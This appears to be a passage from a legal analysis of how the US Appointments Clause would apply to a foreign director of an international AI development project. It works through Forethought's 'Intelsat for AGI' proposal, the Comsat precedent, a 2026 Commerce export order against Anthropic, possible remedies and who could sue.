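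The remedy involving the states would do little for a federal data center, where the President's authority over the agreement matters more. If the director ordered the training run to stop, the President could decide that the agreement did not cover that run, or withdraw from it. Law & Liberty's *Taming International Law with Presidential Supremacy*, a review of the book, describes the power that Ku and Yoo would give him as virtually unlimited. That power would leave the final decision to an elected official, but it would not settle who may direct the engineers while the agreement lasts.

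Another reviewer, in the Federalist Society's *Taming Globalization*, shared the authors' concern about international law but questioned their reliance on popular sovereignty. If the people rule, he asked, why can't an elected majority give lawmaking power to a foreign body, as Europeans have done? For appointments, one answer is that, under *Freytag*, the Clause also limits what elected officials may agree to. The question is harder to answer if the Clause does not cover international officials.

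### What a presumption against self-execution can fix

Bradley's remedy was narrower than Ku and Yoo's. He would presume that the decisions of international bodies are not self-executing, while they would extend that presumption to most modern treaties. In Opinio Juris' *Bradley Book Symposium* (2013), Ku wrote that he and Bradley agreed that the doctrine of non-self-execution could deal with most, but not all, international delegations. Ku thought the treaty language in *Medellín* could be read either way, and that the constitutional difficulties of giving the World Court's judgment direct effect had decided the outcome.

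McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, explains why a presumption might help even though Congress can overcome it. The presumption requires supporters of a delegation to say openly that a foreign body's decisions will bind Americans, which gives opponents a chance to organize. Supporters will probably do so only if they expect large benefits. The presumption also spares judges from having to decide whether a particular international body is worth having.

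Bradley's presumption works well for occasional rulings. If the director's only power were to declare, perhaps once a year, that an American project had broken the agreement, no court would enforce her declaration until Congress had acted. Members of Congress would be responsible for what followed.

It works much less well if she gives the engineers ten instructions a day. The presumption limits only what courts enforce, so the agency's head could still tell the staff to follow her instructions.

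A separate doctrine might stop the agency head from doing this alone. Zaring describes a case in which the federal appeals court in Washington reversed an order in which the communications regulator gave some of its rulemaking power to state commissions. The court said an agency needs clear permission from Congress to give its power to outsiders, partly because "lines of accountability may blur." It later warned that the same rule would apply if the Coast Guard handed its decisions to the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency. So a challenger might defeat an informal arrangement with the director without relying on the Appointments Clause.

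But Congress can give that permission. A statute requiring the staff to obey the director would overcome Bradley's presumption and satisfy the appeals court, though the question about her appointment would remain. According to Opinio Juris, Bradley recognized that non-self-execution could not resolve every delegation problem and drew attention to the unusual power of the NAFTA trade panels.

Daugirdas (2013), in *Bradley Book Symposium*, asked what kind of statute Congress could write if international decisions had no force of their own. Congress could pass a new law for each decision, but it struggles to pass even one, and the United States would break its promises whenever Congress failed to act. If a body gave ten instructions a day, passing a statute for each would be absurd. Congress could instead commit the country in advance to every decision a body makes. Some scholars think this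 recreates the original problem, and the appeals court said the same in the ozone case, but Daugirdas thinks the court was wrong.

Her remaining option is a statute that allows the executive branch to carry out the body's decisions without requiring it to. Congress would need to act only once, and an American official would still decide whether to comply. The drawback, in her view, is that Congress may lose influence to the President. Another difficulty for the data center is that someone would have to make that choice ten times a day without delaying the work or approving everything automatically.

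### The defenders: history, divided power and consent

David Golove thought the critics had assumed what they needed to prove. In *The new confederalism* (2003), he identified a principle behind their arguments that he called "exclusive national democracy." It would forbid the federal government from giving any authority over Americans to officials who do not answer, directly or indirectly, to the American electorate alone. The Constitution does not state this principle. Golove was surprised that scholars looked for it in the Appointments Clause, which he thought was mainly about dividing power among the branches of the federal government.

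He also argued that the founders had not believed in it. Before the Constitution, the states had formed a confederation by agreement, in most cases with only their legislatures' approval. Its Congress considered forming another confederation with friendly European powers. McGinnis, who draws on Golove's work, adds that the confederation could settle boundary disputes between states and that its courts-martial could sentence people to death. The state constitutions had their own rules on appointments, so someone could have raised much the same objection then.

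The history makes it hard to claim that the founders rejected shared government on principle. It is weaker evidence about the Appointments Clause, because the founders wrote the Clause later, for a different kind of government. Golove is not an originalist and did not claim that the founders' views should control the answer today. His account of the Clause's purpose has also become harder to defend, because in *Arthrex* the Supreme Court put great weight on whether voters could trace an official's power back to the President.

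In 2004, Edward Swaine accepted more of the critics' description, agreeing that a body with many member states is hard for any one of them to control and that international commitments tend to last. But he thought these features could serve the Constitution's values, because international bodies disperse authority and can check the national government, much as the states do in a federal system. For example, a President under pressure to finish a dangerous training run might find it harder to ignore an outside director than his own advisers.

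*Freytag* is a problem for this argument because the Court held that the Clause exists partly to keep the appointment power from spreading. Letting a group of foreign governments choose the person who commands federal staff would spread that power widely. Swaine's argument is therefore stronger for a board that has to agree before the United States can release a model than for a director who gives orders, because the director would take away decisions that American officials would share with the board. Swaine himself thought some international delegations remained problematic.

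Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, argued that states keep their sovereignty when they give power to international bodies, because they choose to give it and can nearly always take it back. On her account, a country that joins the WTO and remains free to leave is exercising its sovereignty.

Hathaway admits that consent leaves some problems unsolved. A body may expand its powers beyond the original grant, or a strong country may have pressed a weak one into agreeing. It also matters who within a country consents. The Senate can approve a treaty without the House of Representatives, and the President can make some agreements without Congress at all. Officials may therefore use an international agreement to get policies they could not get at home, or to bind their successors. Hathaway cites research finding that governments were more likely to seek agreements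 with the International Monetary Fund when more people at home could block legislation. An administration that expected its successor to be reckless about AI would have a similar reason to sign such an agreement.

Her solution was to make more agreements by ordinary legislation, which both houses have to pass. McGinnis recommends using treaties instead, which two-thirds of the Senate must approve. He thinks the Constitution, as originally understood, probably allows binding international delegations, but only by treaty. On that view, the NAFTA panels may well be unconstitutional, because Congress approved them by ordinary legislation. An AI agreement could meet both demands if the Senate approved it as a treaty and both houses then passed a law to carry it out, as happened with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

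Neither process would necessarily cure a faulty appointment. Hathaway was answering an objection about sovereignty, and under *Freytag* the political branches cannot consent to a breach of the Appointments Clause. McGinnis, however, argues that the treaty power always included the power to create such bodies. If he is right, the Clause never barred them, so a treaty would not have to waive it. No modern court has adopted his theory.

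### How much power the United States has actually given away

Andrew Guzman and Jennifer Landsidle questioned whether there was much to argue about, maintaining in *The Myth of International Delegation* (2008) that significant delegations are quite rare. McGinnis replied that they had not mentioned the NAFTA panels. He also pointed out that three justices in *Medellín* thought the World Court's judgment did have domestic legal effect. But he agreed that delegations with binding force inside the United States were still uncommon.

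This is reassuring about international organizations in general, but it does not help the director, because her power over federal employees would be one of the exceptions. If such powers are rare, she also has fewer precedents to cite.

Bradley and Ku disagreed about what counts as delegating federal power. In Opinio Juris, Ku discusses Bradley's view that joining the International Criminal Court would not do so, because surrendering a suspect to the court would be like extraditing someone to a foreign country. Ku was less sure, because the court would step in only after deciding that the United States was unwilling or unable to prosecute, and might then try an American for the same crime in the country's place. He also noted that the US government had raised serious constitutional objections in the 19th century to a British proposal for international courts to try slave traders.

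Bradley's comparison to extradition would roughly fit an AI project if the United States sent a model to an international laboratory and let the laboratory's director decide what to do with it there. It would not fit if she came to Virginia and directed federal engineers.

### Only federal positions

Courts could draw three rules from these arguments. The simplest, which the Justice Department adopted in 1995, would apply the Clause only to people who hold positions in the federal government. McGinnis calls the broader theory behind it "categorical permission" because it treats international officials as acting under international law and therefore outside the Clause. The Puerto Rico ruling gives the rule limited support, because the Court asked whether the board's duties were federal before it considered how much power the board had.

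McGinnis's main objection is that people who act only under international law should not be able to change anyone's rights and duties under American law. The same objection came up in the dispute over the trade panels.

McGinnis considers the reply that courts regularly enforce foreign judgments and private arbitration awards. Nobody thinks that a French judge needs a US appointment before an American court can enforce her ruling. But McGinnis notes that an American court can refuse to enforce a judgment that offends public policy. The engineers could not refuse on such grounds unless Congress wrote that exception into the statute.

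Supporters of the rule can add that other doctrines would prevent the worst abuses, but this is only partly reassuring. *The Controlled Substances Act* (2023), an article on international drug control, describes the limits on Congress's power to delegate to international bodies as still unclear.

*Offices and Administrative Delegations* (2024) argues that only Congress can create an office, but that Congress may let officers assign duties to agents who act on their behalf, because this creates no new office. An American project head might try to use this argument as another defense, by treating the director as her agent. But agents take instructions from the officers they serve, and here the director would be instructing the project head.

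### Anyone with significant federal authority

The opposite rule would cover everyone who uses significant federal authority, whoever employs them. Yoo relied on it to argue against the inspections, and Justice Thomas has come close to endorsing it. The Justice Department once held a similar view. In 1988 McGinnis, then a lawyer at the department, told senators on its behalf that giving direct effect to the trade panels' decisions would violate the Clause. But in 2006 the department defended the panels in court.

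The idea still has supporters outside international law. In *Unconstitutional Federalism*, Vebber (2023) argues that joint federal and state programs can become unconstitutional when state officials do things that only properly appointed federal officers may do. If a governor can breach the Clause, the objection is easier to make against a foreign official with no connection to any American electorate.

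The rule might forbid too much. The member states want a director who represents all of them, and McGinnis thinks it hardly plausible that scores of countries could each put an international official through their own appointment process. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how the countries that negotiated the ozone treaty could not agree in advance on how to phase out methyl bromide, so they left the exemptions to later joint decisions. The note is about Congress's power to delegate, but a strict reading of the Clause could make such agreements just as difficult. Zaring also observes that nobody has successfully challenged NATO over its foreign commanders.

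A defender of the rule could reply that it is less drastic than it looks. If it covers only continuing positions, as *Lucia* suggests, it would not apply to arbitrators who decide a single case. It would also let countries create permanent bodies whose decisions bind the United States only under international law, as they did with the WTO.

McGinnis doubts that the WTO's method would work everywhere. It relies on tariffs that hurt exporters, who then press their government to comply. Exporters tolerate this because they benefit from freer trade. They would gain nothing similar from an agreement on AI safety, so they might try to block one enforced through tariffs on their goods. This is a serious practical objection, but *Freytag* suggests that a court would treat it as a reason to design the agreement differently rather than to excuse a breach.

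### Only decisions with legal force of their own

A court could also apply the Clause only when an outsider's decision takes legal effect in the United States without any act by an American official. McGinnis draws this line for international delegations generally. If a decision creates only an international obligation, he argues, Congress or the President must bring it into American law, and voters can hold them responsible. Under this rule, the WTO's adjudicators would need no appointment. The director would probably need one if her order to stop the training run bound the engineers immediately, though she could still argue that the Clause does not cover her kind of post.

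Swaine objected that international obligations can change what the United States does even when they have no domestic legal force. McGinnis replied that many foreign acts have the same effect. If Taiwan restricted chip exports, for instance, the US government might have to change its plans for the data center, but nobody would say that a Taiwanese minister held a US office.

This is a good answer when American officials have a real choice, but it is less convincing when they can blame someone else for the result. McGinnis raised that problem in *Medellín*, where President Bush tried to make state courts follow a judgment whose reasoning his administration had disputed. A supervisor who approved every instruction from the director could likewise tell Congress that the international body was responsible. Courts would need to examine whether she was legally free to refuse and whether she ever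 did.

Foreign vetoes are also a difficult case for this rule. McGinnis argues that Congress could let the President rescue certain companies if interest rates passed a set level, but could not require the heads of certain banks to first declare the rescue in the public interest. By that reasoning, a law that let the United States release a model only with a foreign board's consent would be suspect. The board's refusal would block the release without any American official having to act. In 1996 the Office of Legal Counsel saw no Appointments Clause problem with domestic consent requirements, so an opponent of the veto would have to explain why a foreign board is different.

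*Freytag* is an obstacle to this rule, because the special trial judge was an officer even when he could only propose a decision. The rule can survive if courts also count the powers an official uses before the final decision, such as those the judge used during the trial. Under that reading, the director could need an appointment even if an American had to approve any order to stop the run, provided she had a continuing power to make the engineers run tests or hand over data.

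## A US-led AI project with an international board

Whether the director needs an appointment depends partly on what kind of project she runs. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, sets out a plan detailed enough to test this. It proposes an international organization to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI," after the organization that ran the first worldwide satellite network. It describes the plan as work in progress and does not discuss the Appointments Clause.

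### Who would control Intelsat for AGI

The plan has nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with each other. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries and companies could buy shares later, but only countries could vote.

Voting power would match ownership share. The United States would own 52 percent, and the other founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agreed not to train the most advanced models themselves, leaving 23 percent for later investors.

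Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include choosing the company that builds AGI, deploying a model, releasing its weights and limiting the values the model learns. Forethought would also require two-thirds of the founders to agree, although its draft treaty mentions only the votes.

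The other members could never have more than 48 percent of the votes, so the board could not adopt anything that the American representative voted against. Foreign governments could block a model's release but not order it. But if companies bought the whole 23 percent and their shares did not count in votes, the United States would have just over two-thirds of the remaining votes. The foreign governments' veto would then depend entirely on the requirement for the founders' agreement.

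Stopping a training run is not on the list of major decisions. The United States could therefore continue a run that every other member wanted to stop, unless the members had already agreed on a rule against it. They might get such a rule into the project's general safety policy, which would need a two-thirds vote.

The partners' main protection would be physical. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If technically possible, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Forethought intends these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has built AGI.

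Forethought proposes a board of governors but does not mention a director. Suppose Norway buys a share and the board hires a Norwegian to run the organization day to day.

### Comsat and the 1962 opinion

Forethought took much of this design from the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries formed in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent, so some European countries had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked over a launch, a contract or the budget after 60 days, the United States needed only another 8.5 percent. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

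The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), rather than the US government, managed the satellite system for Intelsat's first 15 years and hired other companies to develop the technology. Congress had provided for Comsat in a 1962 Act, which also required the President to supervise the company's relations with foreign governments and international bodies. Half of Comsat's shares went to telecommunications companies and half to the public. Each group had six representatives on the 15-member board, and the President appointed the other three directors with the Senate's consent.

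This structure largely avoided the problem at the federal data center, because Intelsat's members did not need to command any federal employees. A private company had to carry out their decisions, on satellites that Intelsat owned.

The government had to decide whether the people setting up Comsat were officers. President Kennedy had nominated them as incorporators, but the Senate ran out of time to act, so he used his power to make temporary appointments during a recess. In his *Letter to the Incorporators of the Communications Satellite Corporation* (1962), he told them that they were "not officers or employees of the United States."

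Ten days after the date on that letter, his brother Robert, the Attorney General, reached the same conclusion in the Justice Department opinion *Communications Satellite Corporation* (1963). He advised that neither the incorporators nor the directors whom the President appointed became officers of the United States by being appointed. The Rhode Island Supreme Court's *In re Sundlun* (1991) reports this conclusion but not his reasons.

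The Rhode Island justices took up the question because their governor, Bruce Sundlun, sat on Comsat's board, and the state constitution did not let a governor hold a federal office. They advised him that he could stay on the board. Comsat's shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange, it received no federal appropriations, and its directors owed their duties to the company. In 1955, by contrast, the court had advised an earlier governor that he would have to give up the governorship if he represented the United States at a session of the UN General Assembly.

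Both cases depended on whether the governor would share in federal sovereignty. They concerned a state constitution, so they do not settle who needs an appointment under Article II, but the distinction is useful for an AI project. The American who votes on the board would speak for the government and should have a proper appointment, while a director of the company that builds the model might not need one.

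The 1962 opinion gives the Norwegian director only limited support. It came before *Buckley* and concerned Americans, some of them chosen by the President, who helped run an American company. But its conclusion about Comsat would probably still hold. Under the Supreme Court's 1995 Amtrak ruling, a corporation is part of the government if the government created it for public purposes and permanently controls it. Comsat arguably met the first condition, but the President chose only a fifth of its directors.

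### The Office of Legal Counsel's 2025 opinion

The Amtrak ruling matters even more since the Office of Legal Counsel issued *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025), which updates the Justice Department's 2007 test. The opinion concludes that people need an appointment only if they hold a continuing position that is part of the federal government for constitutional purposes and exercise significant authority in it.

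The Office maintained that its 1996 and 2007 opinions had been largely consistent. That is a generous reading, because the 2007 opinion called part of the 1996 analysis an error. The director's position is better under the 2025 opinion. That opinion does not discuss international organizations, but its reasoning implies that she needs no appointment under the Appointments Clause, however much power she has, if her organization is separate from the federal government.

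The organization's label would not determine whether it was separate. Under the Amtrak test, which the Office applied, the 52 percent vote is a problem because it gives the United States much the same control as a majority of directors would.

There are good replies to this objection. Nine governments would create the organization, and the United States could not make major decisions alone. The US majority might also be temporary, since the draft treaty requires new arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat's members capped the American vote at 40 percent when they replaced their interim agreement in 1973. The Office of Legal Counsel also warned that the Amtrak test came from cases about government corporations and might not fit every organization.

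These replies are probably strong enough, but the majority US share that makes the plan attractive to Washington still carries a legal risk. If a court decided the organization was really part of the US government, the director would need an Article II appointment, and the foreign members of the board might need one too. A 49 percent share would make the organization look more independent, but Congress would be less likely to approve the plan.

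Even if the Appointments Clause did not apply, giving federal power to a body outside the government would, in the Office's view, raise a question of delegation. A private body can have a large and permanent role in a federal program if it is subordinate to a federal agency. If no American could overrule the director, she would not be subordinate to anyone in the government. Courts developed this rule for private groups and might treat an organization of states more leniently, but the project's drafters could not count on that.

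### Five orders

The table applies each test to particular orders and shows whether the director would need an appointment to give them. In every case, her post is permanent, her organization is separate from the federal government, federal law requires people to follow her orders, and no US official has to approve them.

| Order | Rule for federal positions only (also the 1995 test) | Rule for anyone with significant federal authority | Rule for decisions with legal force of their own | 2007 test |
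|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign tasks to federal staff on loan | No | Probably not, because this is routine management | Probably not, because their agency assigned them to her and can recall them | Probably not, because the tasks bind nobody else |
| Allocate a federal data center's computing time | No | Probably, if outsiders compete for the time | Yes, because her allocation is final | Yes, because she decides who may use public property |
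| Stop a federal training run | No | Probably, because she halts a government program | Yes, because staff must stop at once | Probably, because she binds the government |
| Release a federal model's weights | No | Yes, because this is a major policy choice that nobody can reverse | Yes, because no US official has to agree | Yes, because she gives up government property for good |
| Order a private US lab to withdraw a model | No, but the limits on delegation matter most here | Yes, because she regulates a private company | Yes, because the company must obey | Yes, because she binds a third party |

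The first column is the same throughout because that rule depends on the director's position, not on what she orders. The 2025 test gives the same answers if her organization is separate from the government. If it counted as part of the government, the answers would be close to those in the second column.

Each entry also covers one power as if it were her only one, but under *Freytag* a single major power would make her an officer for all her duties.

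The legal status of the order about computing time depends on how much choice the director has. If Congress reserved 30 percent of a data center's time for safety tests and she scheduled the tests, she would be a little like Maine's timber agent, who looked after public land under the governor's rules. If she could also decide whether a German university or an American start-up got the other 70 percent, she would be distributing a public benefit.

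A rule that training must pause whenever a model fails a particular test would not exempt the director from the Appointments Clause under the 2007 opinion, but it might help her case under the 2025 one. According to the 2025 opinion, ordinary federal agents are not officers, partly because their discretion is limited and partly because their powers legally belong to their superiors. The first reason could apply to the director because the rule would limit her discretion. The second would apply only if an American official legally held the power to stop the run and she was acting for that official.

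Ownership matters most for the release of weights. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the organization owns its models. If the director published the weights after a board vote, she would be disposing of the organization's property, and most of the reasons in that row would no longer apply. The US government might still claim a say through export controls, as it did in June 2026.

### When Commerce made a lab withdraw its models

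On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order amounted to a global shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarizing an article by Alan Rozenshtein. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

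About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use one of the models. His letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, named the organizations that no longer needed a license.

Lutnick's order raised no Appointments Clause issue because he is a Senate-confirmed cabinet secretary. Lawyers instead questioned whether export law gave him the power to issue it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called two parts of the department's theory novel: that a model is itself a controlled item, and that giving someone access to it is an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also expressed doubt that the existing rules fitted the order. Rozenshtein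 argued that the government had enormous power over advanced models but no coherent legal standard for using it.

Ten days before the order, the President had set up a voluntary system for the government to review new models for up to 30 days before their release. His executive order expressly did not create mandatory licensing, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), but the law firm still described the review as "not-so 'voluntary.'"

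If the Norwegian director sent Anthropic the same demand, she would face the objection about legal authority and another about her appointment. Her letter would only be a request unless a statute backed it, in which case she would be enforcing federal law against a private company. That is close to what the election commissioners in *Buckley* could not do. If the statute required the Commerce Secretary to issue an order whenever she asked, he would be in the same position as the Patent Office director in *Arthrex*.

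It would be much safer for a foreign director to send the Secretary her evidence and let him decide. Other governments might worry that this would take too long. The June order suggests it need not, since Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day. But Commerce wanted to act in that case, and a foreign director would most need its help when Commerce did not want to act.

### A separate organization with its own property

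The objection is weakest when the organization owns the data centers and pays a private lab to build the model. Forethought proposes hiring one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If the director told the lab to stop a training run, she would be exercising the organization's rights as a customer, and the engineers would obey because their employer had agreed to the contract. Likewise, if the German government used its kill switch on a data center in Virginia, it would be using a power that the owner had given it.

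In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected an Appointments Clause challenge involving the authority that runs Washington's two main airports, reasoning that the Clause has "little relevance" when an entity is not federal. The Office of Legal Counsel endorsed that ruling in 2025. The airports authority leases its airports from the federal government, so the case gives some support to an organization that rents federal land for a data center. The case would help less if federal employees ran the computers.

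The risk grows as more of the project becomes federal. If the Department of Energy leased a building to the organization, the director could probably run what happened inside much as any tenant would. If the department lent ten security experts, it would still control them because it could recall them. If it supplied all the engineers, paid for the computers and owned the model, the director would be running a government program, whatever the project was called.

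Under Forethought's plan, the organization would also regulate its competitors, which raises a problem that separate ownership cannot fix. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations unless the organization approved and could check the work. A private contract cannot bind an American company that refuses to sign it, so Congress would need to pass a law imposing the limit. The organization's permission would then work like a federal license.

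The organization could also change the limit. If it cut the threshold to 10²⁶ operations, a previously lawful training run could become illegal even though no American agency had made a rule. Congress avoided this problem with methyl bromide by tying the phaseout to a fixed version of the treaty's schedule.

The government could reply that the board cannot change the limit without the American representative's vote. This reply is fairly good if she has an Article II appointment and the statute gives her the power to agree, but it would not cover permits that the director granted or refused without a vote. Congress could solve most of the problem by setting the threshold itself and letting a US agency issue permits after hearing from the organization. The partners would then have to trust that agency to be as strict with American labs as they would be.

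The objection is therefore weaker when the organization builds its own model by contract and on its own property, but it applies again when the organization needs American law to control everyone else.

### What the remedies would cost other governments

Most ways of avoiding the objection give an American official the final say, but the partners are trying to prevent the US from having sole control over final decisions.

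Requiring a US officer to approve each important order gives the best legal protection. The officer would exercise the federal power, and the director would look more like the assistants and agents who, according to the Office of Legal Counsel, fall outside the Clause. For the partners, however, the director's orders would become recommendations whenever the US government disagreed. They could respond by withholding supplies they control, and Forethought mentions chips and the lithography machines used to make them. But banning sales of lithography machines would be a clumsy response to a single training run and would take effect slowly.

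A presidential override would suit the partners better. The director's order would take effect at once, and the President or an official he named could cancel it. If she stopped a dangerous run, it would stay stopped until one of them chose to restart it. The partners could also ask that every override be put in writing, be sent to all members and release them from their promises to supply the project. These terms would give the President more reason to avoid an override without taking away his power to use one.

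The override is a weaker legal protection than approval. It would help show that the director was subordinate to the government, as the rule on delegation requires. But if she was an officer, it would not fix a defect in her appointment, because under *Edmond* supervision only makes her an inferior officer, and inferior officers must also be appointed as the Clause requires.

A right to recall federal staff would do less to answer the objection. It would help show that an agency had kept control of its employees, but the director's orders would still bind those who stayed. The partners would also run the risk that the United States could remove the project's engineers overnight. In Forethought's plan, though, most of the engineers would work for a private company, so recall would matter mainly for specialists on loan, such as security staff.

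The board could also choose a director whom the President then nominated and the Senate confirmed. The government has used Article II procedures before for people it did not regard as officers. The President used them to appoint Comsat's incorporators, and the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the President is empowered to make recess appointments of the directors* (1981) cited those appointments when it approved temporary appointments to the board of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. Like Comsat, the Corporation was not a federal agency. Using both procedures to appoint the director could therefore serve as a precaution if it were unclear whether the Clause applied.

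Appointing the director in this way might have side effects. The 2025 opinion leaves open whether such an appointment would make her an officer. If it does, *Slaughter* would probably let the President dismiss her from her American role at any time. The Constitution also bars people who hold certain federal offices from taking pay or a post from a foreign state without Congress's consent. Lawyers may dispute whether this bar covers an organization of states, but Congress could avoid the dispute by consenting in the statute.

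The main drawback for the partners is that the Senate could reject their choice or not vote at all. The incorporators needed recess appointments in 1962 because the Senate had not reached their nominations, even though they were Americans with an uncontroversial job. A Norwegian nominated to a post with power over advanced AI could wait much longer.

If the President accepted the director's decisions in advance, as in the fallback for the trade panels, the partners would be relying on his goodwill, because he or his successor could revoke the acceptance in a day. Advance acceptance is also one of the weaker legal protections, since a court might still find that the director was really in charge.

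For the organization's own project, the partners' best option is probably to have labs agree by contract to follow the director's instructions. Those instructions would hold even if the President disliked them, as long as the lab kept its promise and American law allowed it to. The government could pay its share as a grant, so that the director would not be spending federal money on the government's behalf. President George W. Bush did something similar in 2003. Congress had given a private corporation a fellowship program to run, and he told the department involved to treat the money as a grant to the corporation. The Justice Department noted in 2007 that this avoided concerns about the Appointments Clause.

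A contract could also bind labs outside the project. In return for cheap computing time, a developer might agree to withdraw any model that failed the organization's safety tests. But the developers that most worried the partners could refuse to sign. If Congress barred labs from operating unless they signed, a court would have reason to treat the contract as regulation.

A contract would not protect the partners from the US government either. Commerce could order the lab to cut off foreign nationals, as it did in June 2026, and the director and most of the board might be among them. The partners' data centers abroad and their parts of the weights would then be worth more to them than any promise in the contract.

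A workable agreement would probably use different remedies for different orders. The director could run the organization's own project by contract. Her orders to pause work at a federal data center could take effect at once, subject to an override, although that would leave some legal risk. Releasing a federal model's weights and ordering a private lab to withdraw a model should need a US officer's approval, because these decisions involve the most authority. The partners would lose little by accepting this requirement for weights, since they mostly want to prevent a rash release and could keep their veto over one.

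### Who could sue

Suppose a federal engineer continues a training run after the director orders her to stop it, and her agency suspends her for a month without pay. Her lost pay is a clear injury, though she might have to take her case to an employment board before a court would hear it. If she won, the court could cancel the suspension and order the agency to pay her. It might also declare that staff did not have to obey the director, which would matter far more to the other governments than her pay.

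An engineer at a private lab would have a much weaker case. If her employer suspended her for breaking its agreement with the organization, she could challenge the suspension under her employment contract, but the Constitution generally limits the government, not private companies. In the Amtrak case, the Supreme Court similarly had to decide whether the railroad was part of the government, because an artist named Michael Lebron said it had violated his freedom of speech. A project separate enough from the government to avoid the Appointments Clause would usually be separate enough to defeat the engineer's constitutional claim.

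A developer that the organization regulated would be the strongest plaintiff. A lab that had to withdraw a model earning $50 million a month would clearly have suffered an injury. A lab that could not get permission for a large training run would also have a good case, especially if it had already bought the computers. The organization might be immune from suit, so the lab would probably sue the American officials who enforced the order.

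The lab should object early, because an old doctrine lets courts treat the acts of a wrongly appointed official as valid, partly to avoid undoing years of government work. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court declined to apply that doctrine to a member of the armed forces who had challenged in time the appointments of the military judges who heard his appeal. It held that the judges' decision upholding his conviction was invalid.

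Even a timely and successful challenge to the director's appointment would not necessarily undo everything the director had done. Chief Justice Marshall ruled in 1823 that an Army purchasing agent had not been validly appointed, but he still let the government sue to recover money from him. By the same reasoning, a contractor the director had paid in advance could not expect to keep money for work it had not done.

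If the lab won, a court could bar American officials from enforcing the director's order and let the model return. It might also try to save the arrangement, as the Supreme Court did in *Arthrex*, by letting the Commerce Secretary review the director's orders. That remedy would work only if the director did not need her own appointment or already had one.

The partners would then have the American override they had negotiated to avoid, on terms they had no part in setting. They could protect themselves by planning, as Congress did for the trade panels, for a court ruling that changed the director's powers. An AI agreement might let the other governments suspend their payments and chip supplies until the members negotiated a replacement.
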